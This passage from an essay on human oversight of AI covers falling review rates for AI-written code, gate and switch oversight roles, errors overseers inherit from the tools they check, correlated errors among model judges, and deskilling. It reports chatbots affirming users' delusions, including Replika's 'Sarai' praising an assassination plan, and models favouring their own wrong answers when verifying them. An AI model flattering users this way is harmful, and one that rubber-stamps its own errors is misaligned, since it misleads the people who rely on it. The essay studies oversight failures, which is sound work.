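Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI programs rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

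People at the company were still reviewing pull requests. If 3.1 times as many came in and people reviewed 68 per cent of them, the number they reviewed more than doubled, but the number without any human review rose to about nine times what it had been. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Volume seems the best explanation for most of this. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and allowing for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 per cent more human comments. If reviewers had been skipping AI-written code because they trusted it too much, we would expect them to have reviewed it less often than other code. The pull request comparison isn't an experiment, since developers chose when to use AI and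 the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written.

The company also chose to let many changes through without a person reading them, and late in the period it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. That may have been sensible, or it may have reflected misplaced confidence in the AI reviewers. We can't tell which from the records. Fatigue may also have contributed. Developers who took up AI did more of their work outside normal hours, but the study didn't measure how tired they were or whether their reviews got worse during the day.

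Data from elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. It finds that the human review rate stayed at about 80 per cent for changes without detectable AI use, while the typical rate for AI-written changes was about 8 points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. This again fits an effect of the volume of changes better than a general tendency to trust AI-written code.

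*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from AI agents working with some independence were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. People may also give agents smaller and simpler tasks, so faster merging alone is weak evidence of careless review.

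It is harder to tell whether the decline in human review at He and colleagues' company let more errors through. Developers merged (accepted into the program) 85 per cent of pull requests, down only slightly from 91 per cent. This is weak evidence about quality, because more lenient review would also keep the merge rate high. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than expected given how busy they were.

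He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If the new code had been breaking the product every week, developers would probably have undone more of it. AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people would have caught, or human reviewers may never have caught many.

But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and developers later discover half of the faults, so they undo 25 changes. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 100, but developers discover only a quarter of the faults because fewer of them have read the code, they still undo 25. The rate of undone changes stays the same, while undiscovered faults rise from 25 to 75.

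## Can someone who thinks through a system also oversee it?

How well the lawyer's check works depends partly on where her judgement comes from. So far we have assumed that the judgement is her own, and that she will probably catch an error if she compares a summary with the contract. But if she learned which clauses matter from a year of reading the assistant's summaries, she may overlook the same clause in the contract that the assistant left out.

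### Gates and switches

Rules and policies about AI often call for a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but people use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce an output until they act, and on the loop if the process runs without them but they can step in to change or stop it.

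A small change in design can turn one role into the other. Baum and Laux take an example from an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is just one more step towards automation, but it changes the kind of role the person has, because the computer can now act without any response from them.

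Neither role guarantees scrutiny. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output without reading it is still a gate, while someone who watches closely but never intervenes would still have stopped a bad output. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, in a way that substantially reduces the risks. They regard this as a job for a switch, because an overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision.

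The lawyer has both roles. She is a gate for the advice, because none reaches a client until she gives it, and a switch for the summaries, because the assistant writes and files them whether or not she looks. Baum and Laux think one person can coherently hold both roles. A driver, for example, may have to choose the destination before an automated car will move, and also be ready to take over if it malfunctions. But they warn that a person who helps to run a process may lack the distance to judge it, and may have an interest in not finding fault. Each comparison delays the lawyer's advice by 20 minutes, and if she concludes that the assistant is unreliable, she casts doubt on all the advice she has already given.

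### Judging with a machine or through it

The other distinction in Baum and Laux concerns how the person reaches a judgement. In a "complementary" arrangement, the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. Their example is a judge who weighs a computer's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending alongside the facts of the case and her own legal reasoning. In a "hybrid" arrangement, the person thinks through the system, and the judgement could not have the same content without it. Baum and Laux borrow this idea of an integrated system from work on extended cognition, and they treat the difference between the two arrangements as a matter of degree.

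A person can be a gate or a switch in either arrangement. In one hybrid case, a surgeon uses an augmented-reality display that overlays the view of the patient with scans, live sensor data and AI labels for different tissues. The display shows boundaries and danger zones the surgeon couldn't otherwise see. The surgeon is a gate because nothing happens until the surgeon acts.

In the other example, a clinician in an intensive-care unit oversees an early-warning system that monitors patients and raises alerts on its own. The clinician acts as a switch and can override the system's priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds, or escalate a case it missed. But after long use, the clinician has learned from the system's predictions what a dangerous decline looks like, and those expectations persist even when the clinician overrides an alert.

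Baum and Laux consider the clinician's position precarious because effective oversight requires being able to assess the system at least partly without relying on it, and thinking through the system erodes that ability.

We find the claim convincing for the clinician but less so for the surgeon. Suppose the overlay draws the edge of an exposed bone three millimetres from where the surgeon can see it. The surgeon will notice the misalignment and stop trusting the display, even though it supplies information that nothing else could. If the overlay mislabels tissue below the surface, the surgeon can't see anything that would reveal the mistake. So the surgeon can catch an error only when another source provides information about the same fact. The clinician has plenty of other sources, such as the chart and the patient in the bed, but interprets them with expectations that came from the system.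 If the system underrates the seriousness of a certain kind of slow decline, the clinician may see that decline in a patient and not be alarmed.

The test of what a person could do in principle also doesn't reveal the lawyer's problem. Her judgement about a notice period counts as complementary because she could read any of the contracts, but she relies on the summary alone for 980 of the 1,000. Her ability to make an independent judgement, meaning one she could have formed without the tool's output, protects her clients only when she uses it.

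### What inherited errors cost

We can quantify the clinician's problem by applying it to the lawyer. Let d₀ be the chance that a fully independent check catches an error, and let r be the share of the tool's errors that the checker can't see because they inherited them from the tool. The checker then catches an error with probability d = (1 − r)d₀, which we can substitute into the earlier formula for undetected errors, e(1 − cd).

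Suppose 5 per cent of the assistant's summaries are wrong, an independent check catches 80 per cent of errors, and the lawyer compares all 1,000 summaries with their contracts. The last column of the table shows how many errors she would think she had missed if she assumed her checks were independent.

| Share of errors inherited (r) | Errors caught | Errors undetected | Her estimate of undetected errors |
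|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If she has inherited half of the assistant's errors, she lets as many through as she would if her judgement were independent but she skipped half of the comparisons. The firm's records would still show 1,000 comparisons and 333 hours of work.

She also overestimates the assistant's reliability. When she finds 20 errors and believes she catches 80 per cent, she concludes that there were 25 in all and that she missed five, but she actually missed 30. The more errors she inherits, the more reliable the assistant looks to her, so she may be unable to supervise it even with a complete set of comparisons.

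We know of no measurement of r for a lawyer or a clinician, and it probably differs by kind of error. Comparing two dates takes no learned sense of what matters, so the lawyer should rarely inherit a mistake about a date. Deciding whether an odd clause belongs in the summary takes judgement, which the assistant could have shaped over the years.

### Testing a gauge by its own readings

Someone who worries about inherited errors might ask the tool itself for a second opinion. Philosophers have discussed the problem with this using a case Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She notes that the gauge reads "full" and infers that it was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes the gauge has been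 right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

The case is a problem for reliabilists. If true beliefs from a reliable process are knowledge, Roxanne knows each day how much fuel she has. She also knows what the gauge reads, so she can easily infer that the gauge is reliable. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) attributes to Vogel and Stewart Cohen the argument that reliabilism therefore lets people learn that a source is reliable by using only that source. Such knowledge seems too easy, and Cohen's 2002 work made "easy knowledge" the usual name for the problem. As *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out, the same problem arises if we ask only whether Roxanne is justified in trusting the gauge.

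Philosophers disagree about which step in her reasoning fails. Whichever step it is, she can't use this procedure to oversee the gauge, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have had the same perfect record. The procedure could never have counted a reading as wrong, so the perfect record is no evidence that the gauge works.

The lawyer is in Roxanne's position if she asks the assistant whether each summary is accurate and it answers from what it has already written. The comparison is less exact if the assistant reads the contract again, because a second reading may turn out differently and expose a slip in the first. But a second reading will not expose a mistake that the assistant makes every time. So a second reading by the same model can be of some use as a check, but r may be high, and experiments would have to measure it.

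### How many errors do models share?

A model may fail to correct an error partly because the error is in its own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that language models can correct a mistake when it is attributed to a user or another tool, but often fail to correct the same mistake in their own text. If this were the whole problem, the lawyer could solve it by pasting the summary into a new conversation without saying where it came from.

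*Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own and those of the other five. They judged each answer in a fresh conversation that gave no sign of which model had written it. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own. The study accounted for some models being more lenient than others, so the remaining difference seems to come from a weakness that a model has both when answering and when checking.

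A different company's model should do better, but its errors are not fully independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them.

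Suppose a second model errs on half of the items that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those. It then repeats 30 per cent of the first model's errors. If r is 0.3 and the other figures stay the same, 22 of the 50 errors get through, compared with ten for an independent checker. This is only an illustration, since contract summaries don't have four options to choose from.

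Shared errors make each additional opinion worth less. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth about as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and found that the errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44. By this formula, the six are worth about 1.9 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

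People seem to share fewer errors than models do, at least when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. But the human figures come from other research, and one of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so high correlations are partly due to the forecasting task itself.

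Some pairs of models are much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and a group of less accurate models with public weights. A less accurate checker can be the better choice if it shares few errors with the tool. Suppose a checker shares 5 per cent of the tool's errors and catches 60 per cent of the rest. It catches 57 per cent overall, while a checker that shares 30 per cent and catches 80 per cent of the rest catches 56 per cent.

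Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify such pairs in advance. They measured how similar the patterns in 38 models' texts were by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

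The strongest evidence that leading models can check each other comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Three of them assessed whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. The overlap was low partly because the models differed in strictness. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional items as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps, and a false alarm can't overlap with an oversight. The lawyer mainly needs to know how often two models overlook the same thing, which these figures don't show.

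When models review a piece of work and list its problems, changing the model makes a moderate difference to which problems are listed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the problems listed in two reviews overlapped by 52 per cent when the same model wrote both, and by 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. These figures don't cover problems that both reviews missed.

The lawyer's instructions to the checker may matter as much as her choice of model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had the most trouble noticing omissions in reasoning, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to point to. Models detected 31 per cent of the omissions when told only to look for errors, and 79 per cent when given a list of the types of error to look for, without raising more false alarms on sound reasoning. A missing step in an argument differs from a missing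 clause in a summary, but the lawyer would probably do better to ask a model "Which penalties in this contract does the summary leave out?" than "Is this summary correct?".

### Errors that user and chatbot build together

The errors discussed so far start with the tool and pass to the person, but errors can also pass from the person to the tool. Osler (2025) describes both directions in *Hallucinating with AI*, using the idea that thinking can be distributed over a person and their surroundings.

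Osler's example of an error that starts with the tool involves LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. One day the chatbot lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and he wanders around Manhattan looking for it. If the chatbot also showed him a generated photograph of himself there, he might come to remember the visit. On her view, the chatbot has then distorted his remembering as well as given him a false belief.

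Osler's main example of an error that starts with the user is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the Replika app. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise. A psychiatric assessment found that he had psychosis. The delusion began with him, but Osler argues that he and the chatbot sustained and developed it together.

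She thinks chatbots are unusually good at this because they store and organise a person's thoughts, as a diary would, but also respond like a companion who agrees. People often test their sense of reality against other people, for instance by asking whether they hear a noise too. A chatbot's agreement can feel like that kind of confirmation, even though it is based only on the user's account. In Osler's example, she asks the chatbot Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and it accepts the story and suggests a lawyer.

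Roxanne's gauge at least responded to the fuel in the tank, whatever she believed. A chatbot that builds on its user's account tends to repeat what the user already believes. The formula for undetected errors doesn't cover this case because it treats the error rate as a property of the tool, and the chatbot's error rate depends on what the user says.

The lawyer could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose she misreads a clause as letting her client leave a contract early, and asks the assistant to draft a letter based on that reading. The assistant writes a fluent letter that gives reasons for it. A colleague who sees both her note and the letter may think that two sources support the reading, when the letter only repeats the note.

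Osler's argument is philosophical, and she calls it speculative to suggest that Sarai's responses helped turn Chail's beliefs into action. She accepts that companies may make chatbots less flattering and better at checking facts, but she doubts this will solve the problem, because a chatbot can't look up whether someone's mother has a vault. This limitation seems important to us whether or not the delusion was strictly shared. When the only evidence comes from the user, the chatbot can question the user's reasoning but can't confirm the facts.

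### Can a mind correct itself from the inside?

A defender of extended cognition can reply that no mind inspects itself from outside. When Inga misremembers the museum as being on 51st Street and then sees it on 53rd, her eyesight corrects her memory. Both belong to her, and what she sees often depends on what she remembers, but the correction works because the two don't always fail together. If a person and a tool form one thinking system, the person's eyesight, expertise and common sense can correct the tool in the same way.

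We think this reply succeeds against the view that an overseer must stand outside the system. It doesn't refute Baum and Laux, who require only partial independence. The remaining question is how much independence people keep in practice, and whether they can use it.

The broadest evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, which covers 106 experiments, mostly with older AI systems. Margondai and colleagues report its main results in standard deviations. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

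The last result means that people's changes made the AI's answers worse overall. Our formula can't produce this, because we assumed that a checker never spoils a correct output. Suppose the lawyer wrongly changes 4 per cent of the 950 correct summaries, which introduces 38 errors. If her judgement is independent, she also removes 40, so the total falls by two. If she has inherited half of the assistant's errors, she removes only 20, and her clients would be better off if she left the summaries alone. She would probably spoil fewer than this, because she can reread the contract before changing anything. Someone who judges a medical scan or a job applicant often has no such document to check against.

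The studies that Margondai and colleagues review also show that people can trust AI too much or too little. In one, radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. In another, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In a 2024 study of diagnosis, doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. These doctors could reason without the model, but they gained almost nothing from using it, even though it was much better at the task.

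So partly independent faculties can correct each other only if something shows which of them is wrong. When Inga finds the museum somewhere other than where she remembered it, she knows her memory was wrong. But a doctor whose diagnosis differs from the model's learns only that at least one of them is mistaken. This problem remains however independent the doctor is, and it gets worse as the model improves, because the doctor is then more often the one who is wrong.

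### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Programmers are better placed to check results than these doctors, since they can run a program and see whether it works. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In the terms used here, users can act as a gate, approving each action before the agent takes it, or as a switch, letting it proceed and interrupting when they want to.

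According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions behind them. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

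This is encouraging, because someone who was simply losing interest would probably approve less and interrupt less. Counting approvals would be misleading here, because a new user may approve 50 actions in a row without reading any of them, while an experienced one may follow the work and stop it once, at the right moment.

But users may interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake, such as to add a request or because a more ambitious task needs more direction. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. The agent asks for approval by default, so some new users may approve actions one by one only because they haven't changed the setting. Most importantly, the data don't show how many of the agent's mistakes users missed. If experienced users face twice as many mistakes per turn as new users do, they could interrupt nearly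 twice as often and still catch a smaller share.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the purpose of Article 14 as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to:

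- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The rules are more likely to apply to a hospital's warning system than to the lawyer's contract assistant.

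Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". As worded, Article 22 seems to require a gate, and a person who approves everything unread might satisfy it. Article 14 requires a person who can actually work as a switch, which they think may protect people better.

The list comes close to what we have called supervising, but it doesn't directly require independence. An overseer can know that people tend to rely too much on a system and still have learned from that system what an error looks like. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer who takes over when a system breaks down from one who detects that its output is wrong. If the warning system in the intensive-care unit shuts down, the clinician will know at once and needs only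 the skill to carry on without it. But if it keeps running and misses a kind of decline that the clinician has learned from it to overlook, the clinician may have every ability on the list and still see no reason to switch it off.

Margondai and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. Legal scholars have since applied his argument to Article 14. The evidence above supports a weaker conclusion, since people do improve on a system's results in some tasks, especially those they do better than the system. But a law that requires oversight of every high-risk system will also cover many tasks that people do no better than the system.

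## Can a person resume checking after it has lapsed?

Suppose the lawyer stopped comparing summaries with contracts two years ago, because she hardly ever found a mistake. A client now complains about a missing clause, and she decides to start again. How easily she can do so depends on which of four things she has lost:

- **The habit of checking.** She can open the contracts again tomorrow, although she may find it hard to keep this up.
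- **The skill.** If she has become worse at spotting an odd clause, she will need practice.
- **Her knowledge of how reliable the assistant is.** Her old figure may describe a model that no longer exists, and only new checks can replace it.
- **The records.** If nobody kept the contract as the assistant read it, she can't find out whether the summary was right, however well she reads.

A person can lose one of these and keep the others. A lawyer who moves to another firm keeps her skill but knows nothing about the new firm's assistant.

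### The hardest work with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so a person who once ran the plant by hand and has since only watched it may now be an inexperienced operator. Operators also need more skill than average when they take over, because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual treatment, yet they are out of practice.

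If the plant responds badly to a correction, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Similarly, if the lawyer finds a penalty clause that the summary doesn't mention, she may wonder whether the assistant has made a mistake or she has forgotten that such clauses are routine.

Bainbridge also gives reasons to think the habit is harder to resume than it looks. She notes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. So the lawyer can start checking whenever she likes, but willpower alone may not keep her attentive through a hundred accurate summaries.

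Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 follow-up, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### What airline pilots kept

Much of Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning and older studies of operators. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automatic systems in stages. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 still practised flying with all the aids off.

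The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without an error. The serious mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next.

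The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never looked at the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, compared with seven of the 11 who did look. Background monitoring had worked for those five pilots, since they noticed a problem, but it didn't lead them to check the reading.

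In another failure, a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots checked the other instruments, which didn't help because they all used the same sensor. Fifteen also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

We can't tell from this experiment how much the pilots had declined, because nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which may mean that following along preserves the skill, or only that inattentive people navigate badly. Clearer evidence of a decline comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand skills but became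 significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the flight and recognising abnormal situations, and reading contracts depends almost entirely on mental skills like these.

Casner and colleagues recommend practice as a remedy. But the seven pilots in their study who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in their regular retraining did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had foreseen this problem. She wanted training to teach general strategies because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a lawyer who practises on summaries with missing notice periods may get better at finding missing notice periods but not much better at finding other errors.

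### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The most discussed evidence on skill and recent AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

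This detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the chance that the doctor finds it. If 40 per cent of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors' chance of finding it fell from 71 to 56 per cent. But the detection rates would be the same if that chance had stayed at 71 per cent and the share of patients with an adenoma had fallen from 40 to about 32 per cent.

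The later group of patients was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and included more men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. A more serious worry is that the centres examined almost twice as many patients in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more people from the waiting list. These patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced.

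Critics have also objected, Margondai and colleagues report, that the study's secondary results did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. We find this only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per patient dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 per cent, nearly the same as the relative drop in the detection rate. The drop in adenomas per patient was not statistically significant because such counts vary a lot between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed flat at 0.062 and 0.063 per patient. That is only about 49 growths before and 41 after, so chance could hide a moderate decline, but there is no sign in these figures that the doctors had begun to miss advanced adenomas.

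If the decline was real, it may have a cause other than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like a lapsed habit. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise searching less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that they designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

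A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

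Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. If so, people might be able to resume checking after a lapse. But the Norwegian results don't show a recovery, because the Norwegian doctors may never have declined. It is also possible that they did decline. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and the figures for the experienced ones leave room for a modest decline, though probably not one as large as in Poland. To show that skill returns, a study would have to measure a loss, let people practise without the tool, and measure again.

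### People who never learned to check

The lawyer has a skill to return to, because she read contracts for years before she had the assistant. A trainee who joined the firm last month may never have read one from start to finish without a summary beside it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A firm can lose a skill through turnover even if nobody forgets it. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of those who once read contracts unaided are still there after five years (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

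Trials of AI's effect on learners have had mixed results. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that the AI group scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and had not worked significantly faster. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, also described in the review, those with access to an assistant instead scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and most of that advantage lasted for a week.

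How people use the assistant may explain some of the disagreement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the lowest scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial came from people who delegated the work to the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, and those who had the assistant write text lost their advantage once the assistant was gone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the delegators may already have been less interested in learning.

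An experiment with 95 undergraduates avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got guidance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who reviewed construction engineering with an AI assistant and structured prompting guidance scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides. Students who had the assistant without guidance scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group. Training with AI may also help beginners in endoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

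We take from these trials that a trainee can learn with an assistant, but that handing over the work to it is a poor way to learn. A quiz about a programming library doesn't test whether someone can catch a wrong answer about it. Still, a programmer who doesn't know what a function does is unlikely to notice when a model misuses it.

The firm also can't use work that a trainee produces with the assistant to judge the trainee's ability to check. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Judging them by their performance with AI would have overestimated how well they did afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The difference may partly reflect who chose to ask.

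### Calculators and older adults

Earlier tools prompted similar fears, and some of the evidence on those tools is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite Jared Benge and Michael Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

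The calculator studies count against any general rule that people lose a skill once a machine can do the work. But a calculator usually takes over a small part of a problem and leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, add that pupils typically learn arithmetic before teachers let them use calculators. They contrast this with satellite navigation, which takes over nearly the whole task. People who use it more tend to know their surroundings less well, though poor navigators also have more reason to use it. New drivers may never learn to find their way without it. The contract assistant seems closer to satellite navigation when it does all the reading, and closer to a calculator when the lawyer reads the contract and asks it to add up the payments.

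The result on older adults is less relevant to checking. People in cognitive decline may stop using technology, which would produce the same association. Even if technology does protect the mind in general, the meta-analysis doesn't show that people keep the particular skills their devices have replaced, such as a lawyer's ability to read an indemnity clause.

### A reliability figure that nobody updates

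The lawyer learns the assistant's error rate by checking its summaries, so her figure starts to go out of date once she stops. Suppose she stopped when the assistant got 2 per cent of summaries wrong, below the 2.5 per cent at which a comparison was worth the 20 minutes it took. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that the maker replaces the model, the chance that she is still using the one she measured is about 28 per cent after a year (0.9^12) and 8 per cent after two. The newer models may well be better, and she may still be right not to check, but she no longer knows whether the error rate is below 2.5 per cent.

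A random sample would give her a current figure but, as with inherited errors, it will mislead her if she catches fewer errors than she thinks. Suppose her skill has faded without her noticing, and she compares 500 summaries, as she did before she stopped:

| | Error rate | Wrong summaries in 500 | Share she catches | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she stopped | 2% | 10 | 80% | 8 |
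| Two years later | 3.2% | 16 | 50% | 8 |

The assistant makes ten errors the first time and sixteen the second. She finds eight both times, so she concludes that nothing has changed, although she now misses eight errors instead of two.

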